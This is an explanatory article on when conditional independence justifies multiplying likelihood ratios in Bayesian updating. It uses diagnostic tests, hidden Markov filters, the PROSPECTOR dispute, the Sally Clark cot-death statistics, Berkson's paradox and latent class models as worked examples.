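# Conditional independence of evidence in Bayesian updating: when it holds and when correlated signals overcount

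## What is conditional independence, and why does updating step by step rely on it?

Bayesian updating is a way of revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It uses Bayes' theorem, which links the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence to the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Doctors can reason this way about test results, banks about suspicious payments, and engineers about the position of a vehicle they track with noisy sensors. In each case, somebody wants to know a fact that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a patient has an infection. That fact is called the latent state. People can observe only signals that depend imperfectly on the latent state, such as a fever, a laboratory result, or a payment at an odd hour.

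Most such calculations use sequential updating, which takes the signals one at a time. The observer starts from a probability, adjusts it for the first signal, then adjusts the result for the second. In practice, the adjustment for each signal is usually a fixed factor that doesn't depend on earlier signals. This factor gives the right answer only under a condition called conditional independence, so using it for correlated signals that don't meet the condition leads to errors.

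### Odds and likelihood ratios

The probability that an observer gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence is the prior; the revised probability is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 50% is 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule then takes this form:

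posterior odds on H = prior odds on H × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The upright bar means "given". The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents the odds form as one of the principal inference rules of a Bayesian logic of evidence, whose central idea is that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A symptom that nearly every infected patient shows is therefore weak evidence of infection if nearly every healthy person shows it too.

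For a medical test, the likelihood ratio can be calculated from sensitivity, the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it clears. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and a negative result has a ratio of (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a negative result divides them by 9.

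Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and one patient takes two different tests, each of which flags 90% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A positive result on the first test makes them 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%, and a positive result on the second makes them 9 to 1, or 90%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 900 do not. The first test flags 90 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, so half of the flagged patients are ill. The second test then flags 81 of the 90 who are ill and 9 of the 90 who are not, so 81 of the 90 patients flagged by both tests, or 90%, are ill.

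The last step of that count assumes that the second test still catches nine in ten of the ill patients whom the first test caught, and that it wrongly flags only one in ten of the healthy patients whom the first test wrongly flagged. The definitions of sensitivity and specificity do not guarantee this.

Many people prefer to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, 10% becomes −2.2, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes +2.2, and every positive result in the clinic adds 2.2. A third positive result would add another 2.2 but raise the probability only from 90% to 98.8%. One positive and one negative result cancel, leaving the patient at 10%. The picture of evidence as weights on a scale comes from this addition, which assumes conditional independence, as the head count does.

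### Independence once the state is known

Two observations A and B are conditionally independent given a latent state C if, for every value that C can take,

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

An equivalent statement is P(B | A, C) = P(B | C). Once an observer knows C, learning A does not change the probability of B.

*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) illustrates this with a woman named Carol and her dog. Carol is home 20% of the time before 6 pm and 60% of the time after. The dog barks 10% of the time when she is home and 60% of the time when she is out. Across 100 moments, split evenly before and after 6 pm, the dog barks at 25 of the 50 early ones and 15 of the 50 late ones, so knowing the time helps a neighbour predict the barking. But when Carol is home, the dog barks at 1 of the 10 early moments and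 3 of the 30 late ones, which is 10% in both cases. When she is out, it barks at 24 of the 40 early moments and 12 of the 20 late ones, which is 60% in both cases. The time therefore helps predict the barking only because it helps predict whether Carol is home.

That makes the hour and the dog two separate pieces of evidence about whether Carol is at home. Suppose it is past six and the dog is quiet. The prior is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The hour is 2.25 times as likely to be past six if she is home as if she is out (75% against 33%), and the dog is also 2.25 times as likely to be quiet (90% against 40%). Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of 3.375 to 1, or a probability of 77%. Counting directly gives the same result, since 35 of the 100 moments are both late and quiet, and Carol is at home at 27 of them.

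Salinas and Stanford also give a version of the rule for people who have posteriors but no likelihood ratios. The hour alone would put Carol at home with probability 60%, or odds of 1.5, and so would the silence alone. The combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 divided by the prior odds of two thirds, which is 3.375 again. The division is needed because each assessment already includes the prior. A neighbour who only multiplied the two odds would count the prior twice and arrive at 69%. A cruder rule for small shifts is to add the deviations from the prior, which here gives 40% plus 20 points plus 20 points, or 80%, close to the exact 77%.

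Plain independence, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), is a different property from conditional independence, and Salinas and Stanford stress that neither implies the other. Carol's case has conditional but not plain independence, since barking after six takes up 15% of all moments, whereas plain independence would make it 20%. The same is true of the clinic, where 18% of all patients test positive on the second test, but 50% of those with a positive first test do. The results correlate strongly across all patients, as they should if both tests respond to the disease. A correlation in the raw data is therefore an objection to multiplying likelihood ratios only if it remains among patients who have the disease, or among those who lack it.

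Signals can also be independent overall but dependent given the state. If two fair coins are tossed and the latent state is whether they match, the coins are independent, but given that they match, seeing one determines the other. Seeing both coins shows whether they match, but either coin alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about it. An observer who multiplied the separate ratios would therefore get 1 and learn nothing about whether the coins match.

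Conditional independence is defined without reference to causes. Salinas and Stanford illustrate this by relabeling the same 100 cases, so that the latent state is whether a car crashes within a year and the evidence is the car's age and the driver's record. In the first story the hour influences Carol and Carol influences the dog, while in the second the car and the driver both influence the crash. The calculation is identical, and the answer is again 77%. They are right about the arithmetic, but the stories differ in how much reason they give to expect conditional independence. If the dog responds only to Carol's presence, the proportions have to satisfy it. With cars and drivers, they would satisfy it only by coincidence.

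### Why "every value" matters

Multiplying the numerators of the likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent given H, and multiplying the denominators is valid only if they are independent given not-H. Both requirements can hold for a single yes-or-no question, as in the clinic example, but they conflict when there are three or more rival hypotheses.

In the 1970s, a scheme for rule-based computer programs updated each hypothesis against its own negation. To let evidence accumulate, it assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent given each hypothesis on the list and also given the negation of each. Johnson (1985) proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that, under these assumptions, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any one hypothesis.

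This is because a negation groups different states together. Johnson's example is a physical quantity that two instruments measure with independent errors. In a simple numerical version, the quantity is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and each instrument shows the true value 80% of the time and each of the two wrong values 10% of the time. The readings are independent given the true value, but they are dependent given only that the value is not 2. The value could then be 1 or 3, and the first reading is strong evidence of which, so it is also evidence about the second reading. Updating by multiplying the two likelihood ratios for "2" against "not 2" gives a 2.4% probability of 2, whether the instruments show 1 and 1 or 1 and 3. The correct probability is 1.5% for 1 and 1, and 5.9% for 1 and 3.

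The remedy is to keep a separate probability for each state, multiply each one by the probability of the observation given that state, and rescale them to add up to 1. Johnson concluded that for several exclusive hypotheses this weaker assumption may be useful, but the double one is too restrictive. His point also applies to the simple case, where dividing patients by whether they have the disease is safe only if the patients in each group are alike as far as the tests are concerned.

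### What the chain rule allows

Sequential updating as such needs no independence at all. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any events whatever, splits the joint probability of two observations into steps:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁)

The same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing one line by the other and multiplying by the prior odds gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not-H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H, E₁)

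The first two factors on the right are the odds after the first observation. An observer can therefore use the posterior from one observation as the prior for the next, provided that the ratio for the new observation is calculated given the earlier one. For a third observation, the observer needs its probability given H, E₁ and E₂, and so on. The order of the observations does not affect the final result, because every order factors the same joint probability.

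The derivation uses conditional independence at only one step. *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers* (Mitchell, 2017) derives the two-signal case line by line. The line in which the first signal's probability still depends on the second is true of probabilities in general, and only the next line, which drops the second signal from the condition, assumes conditional independence. In the notation above, the corresponding step replaces P(E₂ | H, E₁) with P(E₂ | H). The likelihood ratio is then a fixed property of the test that a manufacturer can print on a leaflet, rather than a number that depends on all the patient's earlier results.

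In the clinic example, the exact calculation uses the second test's sensitivity among ill patients who tested positive the first time, and its false-positive rate among healthy patients who tested positive the first time. If these are 90% and 10%, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 9, as before. If the second "test" only reruns the first on the same stored image and always returns the same answer, both probabilities are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the patient's probability of illness stays at 50%. Sequential updating with the proper ratio is correct in both cases, while using a fixed factor of 9 is correct only in the first.

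The statistician I. J. Good defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds. His definition, which appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?*, always includes a condition G for what the observer already takes as known. When a second observation comes in, G includes the first, so the weight of the second is relative to the first. Conditional independence is the special case in which the earlier evidence can be removed from G without changing the weight.

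Robots do this sort of updating many times a second. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a robot estimates whether a door is open. After one sensor reading, the probability that it is open is two thirds. The next reading has probability 0.5 if the door is open and 0.6 if it is closed, so the odds fall from 2:1 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%. The slides first give the general formula, in which the new reading depends on the door and on all earlier readings. They then simplify it by assuming that the new reading is independent of the earlier ones given the state of the door. Under this assumption, the robot can discard the old readings, because its current probability already includes all the information they give about the door.

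### How much measurement the assumption saves

Without conditional independence, we have to measure how the signals behave jointly. With n yes-or-no signals there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of results, and a full description needs the probability of each pattern among true cases and again among non-cases. The probabilities in each group add up to 1, so one in each group can be calculated from the others, and Mitchell's total is 2(2ⁿ − 1). With conditional independence the total is 2n, one per signal among the cases and one per signal among the non-cases.

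| Yes-or-no signals | Numbers to estimate, no assumption | Numbers to estimate, conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 62 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 20 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 60 |

(For thirty signals Mitchell's text has "more than 3 billion", but his formula gives a little over 2.1 billion.) The number of parameters understates the difficulty, because a reliable estimate needs several observations of each pattern, and some patterns are very rare. Among 100 ill patients in the clinic, two independent tests would both miss one. Five such tests would all miss one ill patient in 100,000. Measuring that last pattern directly would take hundreds of thousands of ill patients. A few hundred are enough to estimate each of the five sensitivities, and because the tests are independent, multiplying their miss rates gives the pattern's probability.

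The figures need not come from the same study. Salinas and Stanford point out that it is enough to know how each signal relates to the latent state separately, without measuring all the signals and the state on the same people at the same time. If one hospital evaluates a blood test and another evaluates a scan, a doctor can combine the two without ever having seen a patient take both. This is a large part of the assumption's appeal, but it also means that the people who rely on it most tend to lack the joint measurements that would show it to be false.

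If test results are conditionally independent, even weak evidence adds up. Salinas and Stanford consider a test with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 75%, used on patients of whom half are ill. One positive result doubles the odds of illness, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. Four positive results out of four raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. That figure depends on each later result being as informative as the first.

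### When the latent state changes

So far the latent state has stood still while the evidence came in. Often it does not: infections clear, weather turns, vehicles move. The Bayes filter is sequential updating for a latent state that may itself change between observations, and it alternates between two steps. The first, prediction, carries the current probabilities forward through whatever change may have happened:

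predicted P(state is j now) = sum over all i of P(state moves from i to j) × P(state was i)

The second, correction, is the ordinary Bayesian update, with the prediction as the prior:

new P(state is j now) ∝ P(new observation | state is j) × predicted P(state is j now)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the observer rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the state can take only a limited number of values, the model behind these steps is a hidden Markov model. It is called "hidden" because nobody sees the state and "Markov" after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. For quantities that vary continuously, with linear changes and bell-shaped errors, the same two steps become the Kalman filter. In *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (2023), Särkkä and Svensson run a Kalman filter on a simulated car and cut the typical error in its position from 0.77 with the raw measurements to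 0.43.

Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Inference in Hidden Markov Models Part 1*, give the example of a guard in an underground installation who wants to know whether it is raining but can only see whether the director arrives with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.7 after a rainy day and 0.3 after a dry one. The director carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so seeing an umbrella has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of rain. The guard initially puts the probability of rain at 50%.

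On the first day the director has an umbrella, and the probability of rain rises to 82%. Before the next morning the guard must allow for a change in the weather, which lowers the probability to 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.3, or about 63%. The director then brings an umbrella again, and the probability rises to 88%. If the weather could not change, each umbrella would have multiplied the odds by 4.5, giving 95% after two days. The prediction step correctly discounts the first day's evidence, because yesterday's umbrella is weaker evidence about today's weather than about yesterday's. However many umbrellas the guard sees in a row, the probability of rain in this model never rises above about 90%, whereas for a fixed state it would approach 100%. If the probability of the weather staying the same were 1, the prediction step would do nothing, and the filter would reduce to multiplying odds, as in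 the clinic example.

The filter makes two separate assumptions. The first is that, given the present state, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. This is the Markov property. The second is that, given the present state, the present observation does not depend on earlier states or observations. This is conditional independence of the measurements, which Gao calls the "sensor Markov assumption", a name that makes the two easy to confuse. In Särkkä and Svensson's proof of the filter, the Markov property removes past measurements from the prediction step, and the conditional independence of the measurements removes them from the correction step. Without both assumptions, the calculation would have to include the whole past and would grow with every new reading. Gao's model also keeps its probabilities the same from day to day, a convenience the filter does not need.

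Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If rain tends to come in three-day spells, the weather two days ago helps predict today's even when the guard knows yesterday's, so the prediction step is wrong even if the assumption about the umbrellas holds. Gao handles this with a higher-order chain, in which each state depends on the previous two or more. If instead the director leaves the umbrella at the office whenever it was needed the day before, the correction step is wrong even if the weather is Markovian, because yesterday's umbrella helps predict today's even when the guard knows it is raining.

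Whether observations are conditionally independent depends on what the latent state includes. In the Gilbert–Elliott channel, a standard model of a noisy communication line, the line switches between a good regime with few errors and a bad one with many, so errors come in bursts. If the latent state is only the transmitted bit, the errors are conditionally dependent, because one corrupted bit makes the next more likely to be corrupt even for a receiver who knows what the sender sent. Särkkä and Svensson instead define the state as the pair of bit and regime, which has four possible values. Given that pair, the errors are independent. In their simulation, the filter's most probable state was wrong 11% of the time, compared with 14% for a receiver who assumed that the line never made an error.

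## When is the assumption plausible, and how can it be checked?

On the noisy line, the errors became independent once the state included the regime, because the regime was the only other thing they had in common. More generally, conditional independence is plausible when the latent state is the only cause the signals share, each signal has its own independent noise, and no signal influences another. A blood test and a scan for the same disease may well meet these conditions, but not if another illness affects both tests or the radiologist reads the blood result before looking at the scan. Even very different blood tests share noise if they use the same contaminated sample.

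These conditions concern how signals arise, whereas multiplying likelihood ratios requires an equality between probabilities. Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, published in 1956, connects causes with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* states it formally. Suppose two simultaneous events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other. According to the principle, they have an earlier common cause C that makes each of them more probable, and they are independent both given C and given not-C.

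Philosophers say that C "screens off" A from B. A little algebra then gives the size of the correlation that C produces:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)]

In the clinic example, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 5.76%. This equals the difference between the 9% of patients who test positive twice and the 3.24% expected if the tests were unconditionally independent, so the disease accounts for all of the correlation between the tests.

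The principle implies only that some cause screens off the signals, and that cause may not be the one the observer wants to know about. Its main use in combining evidence is as a warning that if two test results still correlate among patients who all have the disease, something besides the disease connects them.

### States that are too coarse

Signals often remain correlated given the latent state because the state's description leaves out a relevant detail. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give disease severity as a typical example. Many infections are easier to detect when they are severe, so different tests on the same infected patient tend to agree.

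Suppose 200 patients are ill, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Each of two tests flags 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, and the tests are independent within each group. Each test therefore has an overall sensitivity of 60%.

| Result | Severe (100) | Mild (100) | All ill patients (200) | Expected from 60% sensitivity and independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 81 | 9 | 90 | 72 |
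| Only one positive | 18 | 42 | 60 | 96 |
| Both negative | 1 | 49 | 50 | 32 |

The second test flags 75% of the ill patients the first test flagged, but only 37.5% of those it missed. A doctor who knows only that a patient is ill can therefore predict the second result better by looking at the first. A second negative result is also much less reassuring than the first, because the patients one test misses are mostly mild cases, which the other test tends to miss too.

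Dividing the state more finely solves the problem here. If the doctor keeps separate probabilities for "severe", "mild" and "healthy", the results are independent given each of the three. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a common cause can take many values, we would expect each value to screen off the effects from one another, but they may not stay screened off when the values are sorted into two groups.

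### Rival hypotheses and their negations

The negation of a hypothesis is a coarse state of this kind, and it led to a dispute among computer scientists and philosophers in the early 1980s. The dispute arose over PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program that assumed, as described earlier, that pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation. Edwin Pednault, Steven Zucker and L. V. Muresan claimed in 1981 that with three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, this assumption prevents any evidence from changing any probability.

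Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, refuted them with a counterexample. It has three equally probable hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. The first piece of evidence has a probability of one half under every hypothesis, and the second is certain under the first hypothesis and impossible under the other two. Both independence conditions hold, yet observing the second piece of evidence proves the first hypothesis. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in an older theorem that the three had relied on. He left open whether their claim would hold if the evidence could not rule out any hypothesis.

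Johnson showed that it would not, but he salvaged the weaker limit described earlier, of one useful piece of evidence per hypothesis. His proof is short. Let a and b be the overall probabilities of two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂, let aᵢ and bᵢ be their probabilities given hypothesis Hᵢ, and let hᵢ be the prior probability of Hᵢ. Independence given Hᵢ and given its negation together require

[P(E₁ and E₂) − aᵢbᵢhᵢ] × (1 − hᵢ) = (a − aᵢhᵢ) × (b − bᵢhᵢ)

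Multiplying this out and adding it up over all n hypotheses leaves

(n − 2) × P(E₁ and E₂) = (n − 2) × a × b

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and the equation imposes nothing, which is why the clinic example is safe. With three or more, E₁ and E₂ have to be independent overall. That is already a strange thing to ask of two signals about the same fact. Putting it back into the first equation gives

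(a − aᵢ) × (b − bᵢ) = 0

For every hypothesis, then, at least one of the two brackets is zero, and the evidence it stands for has no effect.

Johnson's example with four equally probable hypotheses shows how restrictive this is. E₁ has probabilities of 1/3, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2 under the four hypotheses, and E₂ has probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Observing E₁ lowers the first hypothesis from 25% to 17%, raises the second to 33%, and leaves the other two unchanged. Observing E₂ lowers the third to 17% and raises the fourth to 33%. Both observations are informative, but evidence for any one hypothesis cannot accumulate, because only one of the observations changes its probability.

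Glymour viewed the program more favorably than its critics did, since its assumptions still allow learning by elimination, in which one observation settles the matter. That is true, but few real signals are decisive, and the scheme was meant to accumulate weak evidence. He also noted that Judea Pearl and Jin Kim had already proposed keeping only independence given each hypothesis. This is the version with a causal justification, because "the patient has influenza" can screen off two symptoms from each other, whereas "the patient has something other than influenza" usually cannot.

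### Causes that nobody measured

Sometimes the missing cause is not part of the latent state. Keddie and colleagues mention other parasites that can make several tests come out positive in people without the infection in question. Similarly, HIV tests can cross-react, and an honest customer's travel can set off several fraud alerts.

According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark on 9 November 1999, by ten votes to two, of murdering her two baby sons. The defense maintained that the deaths were natural. An expert witness told the court that the chance of two deaths from sudden infant death syndrome (cot death) in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. The figure came from a large British study of infant deaths, which put the risk of one such death at 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three main risk factors and then squared it. The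 Independent's *Child abuse expert 'used statistics out of context' at cot death trial* reported that the study's chief author later said he had never meant the result as a real estimate.

Here the latent state is whether the deaths were natural, and the two deaths are the evidence. The chain rule requires the risk of a second death given the first, but squaring uses the risk in a family that has lost no child. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called squaring statistically invalid. It would be right only if such deaths arose independently within families, and the court had heard no evidence that they did. There were strong reasons to expect otherwise, since unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely. The Society added that the error was probably very large and that it was biased against the defendant.

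An appeal court overturned Clark's convictions in 2003, after new evidence that one of the boys might have died of natural causes. According to a lawyers' summary, the LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, the court thought the statistics should never have been presented to the jury as they were, and would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

In *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*, Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) estimated how much of the dependence comes from three known risk factors: smoking in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already has children. The risk of one death is 1 in 8,543 with none of these factors, 1 in 1,616 with one, 1 in 596 with two and 1 in 214 with all three. They assumed that deaths are independent within each of these groups, so squaring is correct there. In the model, families with all three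 factors have only 1.7% of births but about 11% of first deaths and 36% of second deaths. Their share of second deaths is higher because a family that has lost one child is more likely to belong to a high-risk group. Across all families, the risk after a first death is 1 in 679, about twice the general risk of 1 in 1,300, so squaring the general risk understates the model's chance of two deaths by about half.

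There are probably shared risks beyond the known factors. The team applied the model to a support program for 6,373 bereaved families, assuming that the risk factors were unusually common in these families. It predicted 14 second deaths, close to the 18 the program had recorded. With the frequencies from the original study, the model predicted only 5, with a range of 2 to 11. Campbell and colleagues themselves conclude that squaring is valid only if all the shared risks have been identified, and that nobody can quantify the effect of the unidentified ones for a given family.

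Direct counts also show a higher risk among siblings. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, followed all 2.67 million births in Denmark from 1978 to 2016. Siblings of a child who had died of SIDS had 4.27 times the general risk, or 3.5 times after adjusting for the mother's age and education. Only eight siblings died, so the uncertainty is wide, from 2.1 to 8.5 for the first figure. The study could not separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home. Garstang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy*, report a rate ten times the national one among 6,608 later-born children in the British support program. Their count includes accidents, illnesses and homicides, while the national rate covers only unexplained deaths. Counting only unexplained deaths in both rates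 lowers the ratio to between five and seven.

The error at the trial had two parts. Plus Magazine published an early estimate that the chance of a second cot death after a first was around 1 in 100, which makes the chance of two in one family about 1 in 130,000. The jury heard a figure about 560 times smaller. A factor of about 43 comes from starting with a family without risk factors instead of an average one, and the remaining factor of 13 comes from ignoring the dependence between the deaths. Later evidence suggests that even 13 is too high. According to Patient Care Online's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say*, Chris Bacon and colleagues reviewed studies with ratios from 1.7 to 10.1 and judged most of them to be overestimates. With the Danish ratio, the chance of two deaths in an average family is about 1 in 400,000, compared with 1 in 1.7 million from squaring the chance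 of one.

None of these numbers is the probability that Clark was innocent. To estimate that, as the Royal Statistical Society explained, one has to compare how probable the deaths are under each explanation. Murders within a family are not independent either, since a parent who has killed one child is more likely than other parents to kill again, so both sides of the ratio should be corrected for dependence. In *A Royal Confusion About Probabilities*, Sesardic disputes the statisticians' advice on both the priors and the likelihoods. Garstang and colleagues report that, of 26 families with repeated deaths, 12 lost both children without any explanation, while in two families homicide was the established or probable cause of every death.

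### Cases selected on their signals

The way cases are selected can also make evidence dependent, even with no shared cause. Suppose a hospital admits only those clinic patients who test positive on at least one of the two independent tests. Of the 900 healthy patients, 9 test positive twice, 81 on the first test only and 81 on the second only, so the hospital admits 171. Among these, every patient with a negative first test has a positive second one, because the hospital would not have admitted him otherwise. After a positive first test, the chance of a second positive is only 10%. The two tests are therefore strongly and negatively correlated among the admitted healthy patients, although the tests themselves have not changed. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson.

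The hospital also admits 99 of the 100 ill patients, of whom 81 test positive twice. Among its patients with two positive results, 81 of 90 are ill, so the correct probability is still 90%. But a researcher who measures the tests on the hospital's patients will find a sensitivity of 91% and a false-positive rate of 53%. Multiplying the resulting likelihood ratios gives a probability of only 63%, so in this case the assumption understates the strength of the evidence.

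The effect is hard to avoid, because organizations tend to investigate cases that have already raised a signal. Banks look into payments with alerts, and doctors order an expensive confirmatory test for patients who have tested positive on a cheap one. So the cases whose true status is recorded are the ones where selection has distorted the relation between the signals.

### Checking against known cases

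If a researcher does know the true state of each case in an unselected sample, checking the assumption is simple in principle. Within each state, she compares how often the signals occur together with the product of their separate frequencies. In the example with mild and severe cases, 90 of the 200 ill patients tested positive twice, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 × 200 = 72 expected under independence. She then makes the same comparison among the healthy.

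A small study can miss dependence that is large enough to matter. For example, if two tests each have 90% sensitivity and their results have a correlation of 0.2 among ill patients, 2.8% of ill patients will test negative on both, compared with 1% under independence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. For a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 800. A study of fifty patients that finds "no significant correlation" is therefore very weak evidence of independence.

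Comparing signals two at a time is not enough either, because signals can be independent in every pair and still dependent as a set, like the two coins and whether they match. With many signals, combinations of all their values are too rare to compare.

Another check is to test the combined prediction instead of the signals. Salinas and Stanford suggest using their combination formula as a benchmark when researchers have measured all the variables together. They predict the probability of the latent state from each signal's separate relation to it, then compare the prediction with how often the state occurs in cases that show both signals. For Carol and her dog, the formula predicts a 77% chance that she is at home when it is late and quiet, and she is at home at 27 of the 35 such moments, also 77%. To judge whether a discrepancy could be due to chance, they resample the counts behind each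 input probability and see how much the prediction varies.

This check is more lenient than a comparison within each class. If dependence makes a pair of signals 1.5 times as common as independence predicts among both the ill and the healthy, the two effects cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the posterior is right even though both independence conditions fail. The check is therefore enough for an observer who only wants the posterior, but it has to be run for every combination of results, since effects that cancel for two positives may not cancel for two negatives.

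### Checking without known cases

For many diseases there is no perfect test, so nobody knows for certain which patients belong in which class. Latent class models are the standard way around this. They treat the true condition as an unobserved variable and estimate its frequency, together with the accuracy of every test, from the pattern of agreement between tests. In the simplest version, the probability of any pattern of results is

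P(pattern) = prevalence × (product of the tests' probabilities if ill) + (1 − prevalence) × (product of the tests' probabilities if healthy)

The two products express conditional independence, which the model assumes. It needs this assumption to infer the tests' accuracy from how often they agree. If illness is the only reason for tests to agree, then tests that agree often must be good at detecting illness.

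Whether we can also check that assumption from the data depends on the number of tests. Two yes-or-no tests produce four patterns of results, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities). Three tests give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves none for checking the model. The observed patterns can clearly contradict the model only if there are at least four tests, which give fifteen numbers for nine unknowns.

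To examine what happens when the assumption is wrong, Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 people, half of them infected, who each took five tests. Four were like blood tests for antibodies, with a typical sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 90%. The fifth was like a bacterial culture, with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. There were four settings, in which the antibody tests were dependent among the infected, among the uninfected, in both groups or in neither. For each setting, the team generated 1,000 data sets and analyzed every one with five models.

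When the antibody tests were dependent among infected people, the independence model's 95% intervals for their sensitivity contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Coverage was worst for the specificity of the culture, the one test that was independent of all the others. Those intervals contained the true value in only 8% of data sets, because the model attributed all agreement between antibody tests to infection and so treated culture results that disagreed with them as errors. Assuming independence was still much better than the common shortcut of treating the culture as infallible, which produced no intervals for the specificity of the antibody tests that contained the true value.

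The team also looked at real results from 320 feverish patients in Thailand whose doctors suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive for 69 patients. The independence model predicted 49, and a model that allowed the antibody tests to be dependent among both infected and uninfected patients predicted 65. The estimated specificity of one antibody test also depended on the model, falling from 87% under independence to 76% under the more general model.

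In this example the misfit was visible. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested how often such misfit is visible. They simulated four tests, with tests 1 and 2 dependent among ill patients and all other pairs independent. They fitted the independence model to 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and strength of dependence, and applied three common checks. A residual correlation plot shows the difference between the observed and predicted correlations for each pair of tests. The χ² and G² statistics measure the distance between observed and predicted frequencies, either for all patterns of test results together or for one pair of tests at a time.

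| Check | Dependence missed, all data sets | Missed with 500 patients | Missed with 5,000 patients | Flagged the dependent pair | Flagged tests 3 and 4 instead or as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation plot | 25.7% | 41.5% | 13.1% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| G² | 35.5% | 57.9% | 19.5% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| χ² | 32.5% | 49.3% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

The checks missed the dependence in about a quarter to a third of all data sets, and in about half of those with 500 patients. The simulated correlations among ill patients were strong, at 0.5 and 0.9. The checks detected the dependence less often at 0.5 than at 0.9, and they would presumably miss weaker dependence even more often. Every data set contained a dependence, so the study could not measure how often the checks wrongly flag independent tests.

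Okkaoglu and colleagues explain why the checks can identify the wrong tests as dependent. The fitting procedure gives priority to the pair with the strongest agreement, which is usually the dependent one. In a setting where all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity, tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of patients instead of the 82% expected under independence. The model predicted 86% agreement for this pair by raising the estimated sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 and lowering the estimated specificity of tests 3 and 4. As a result, it predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree on 79% of patients, but they agreed on 82%, so the misfit appeared in the independent pair. Stronger dependence made the checks even less likely to flag the right pair.

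The checks did identify the right pair when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. But the independence model's accuracy estimates were already about right in those settings, so the warning was least needed there. The errors were larger in other settings. Across all settings, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and only about 18% of its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value. With 5,000 patients, only about 5% did, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

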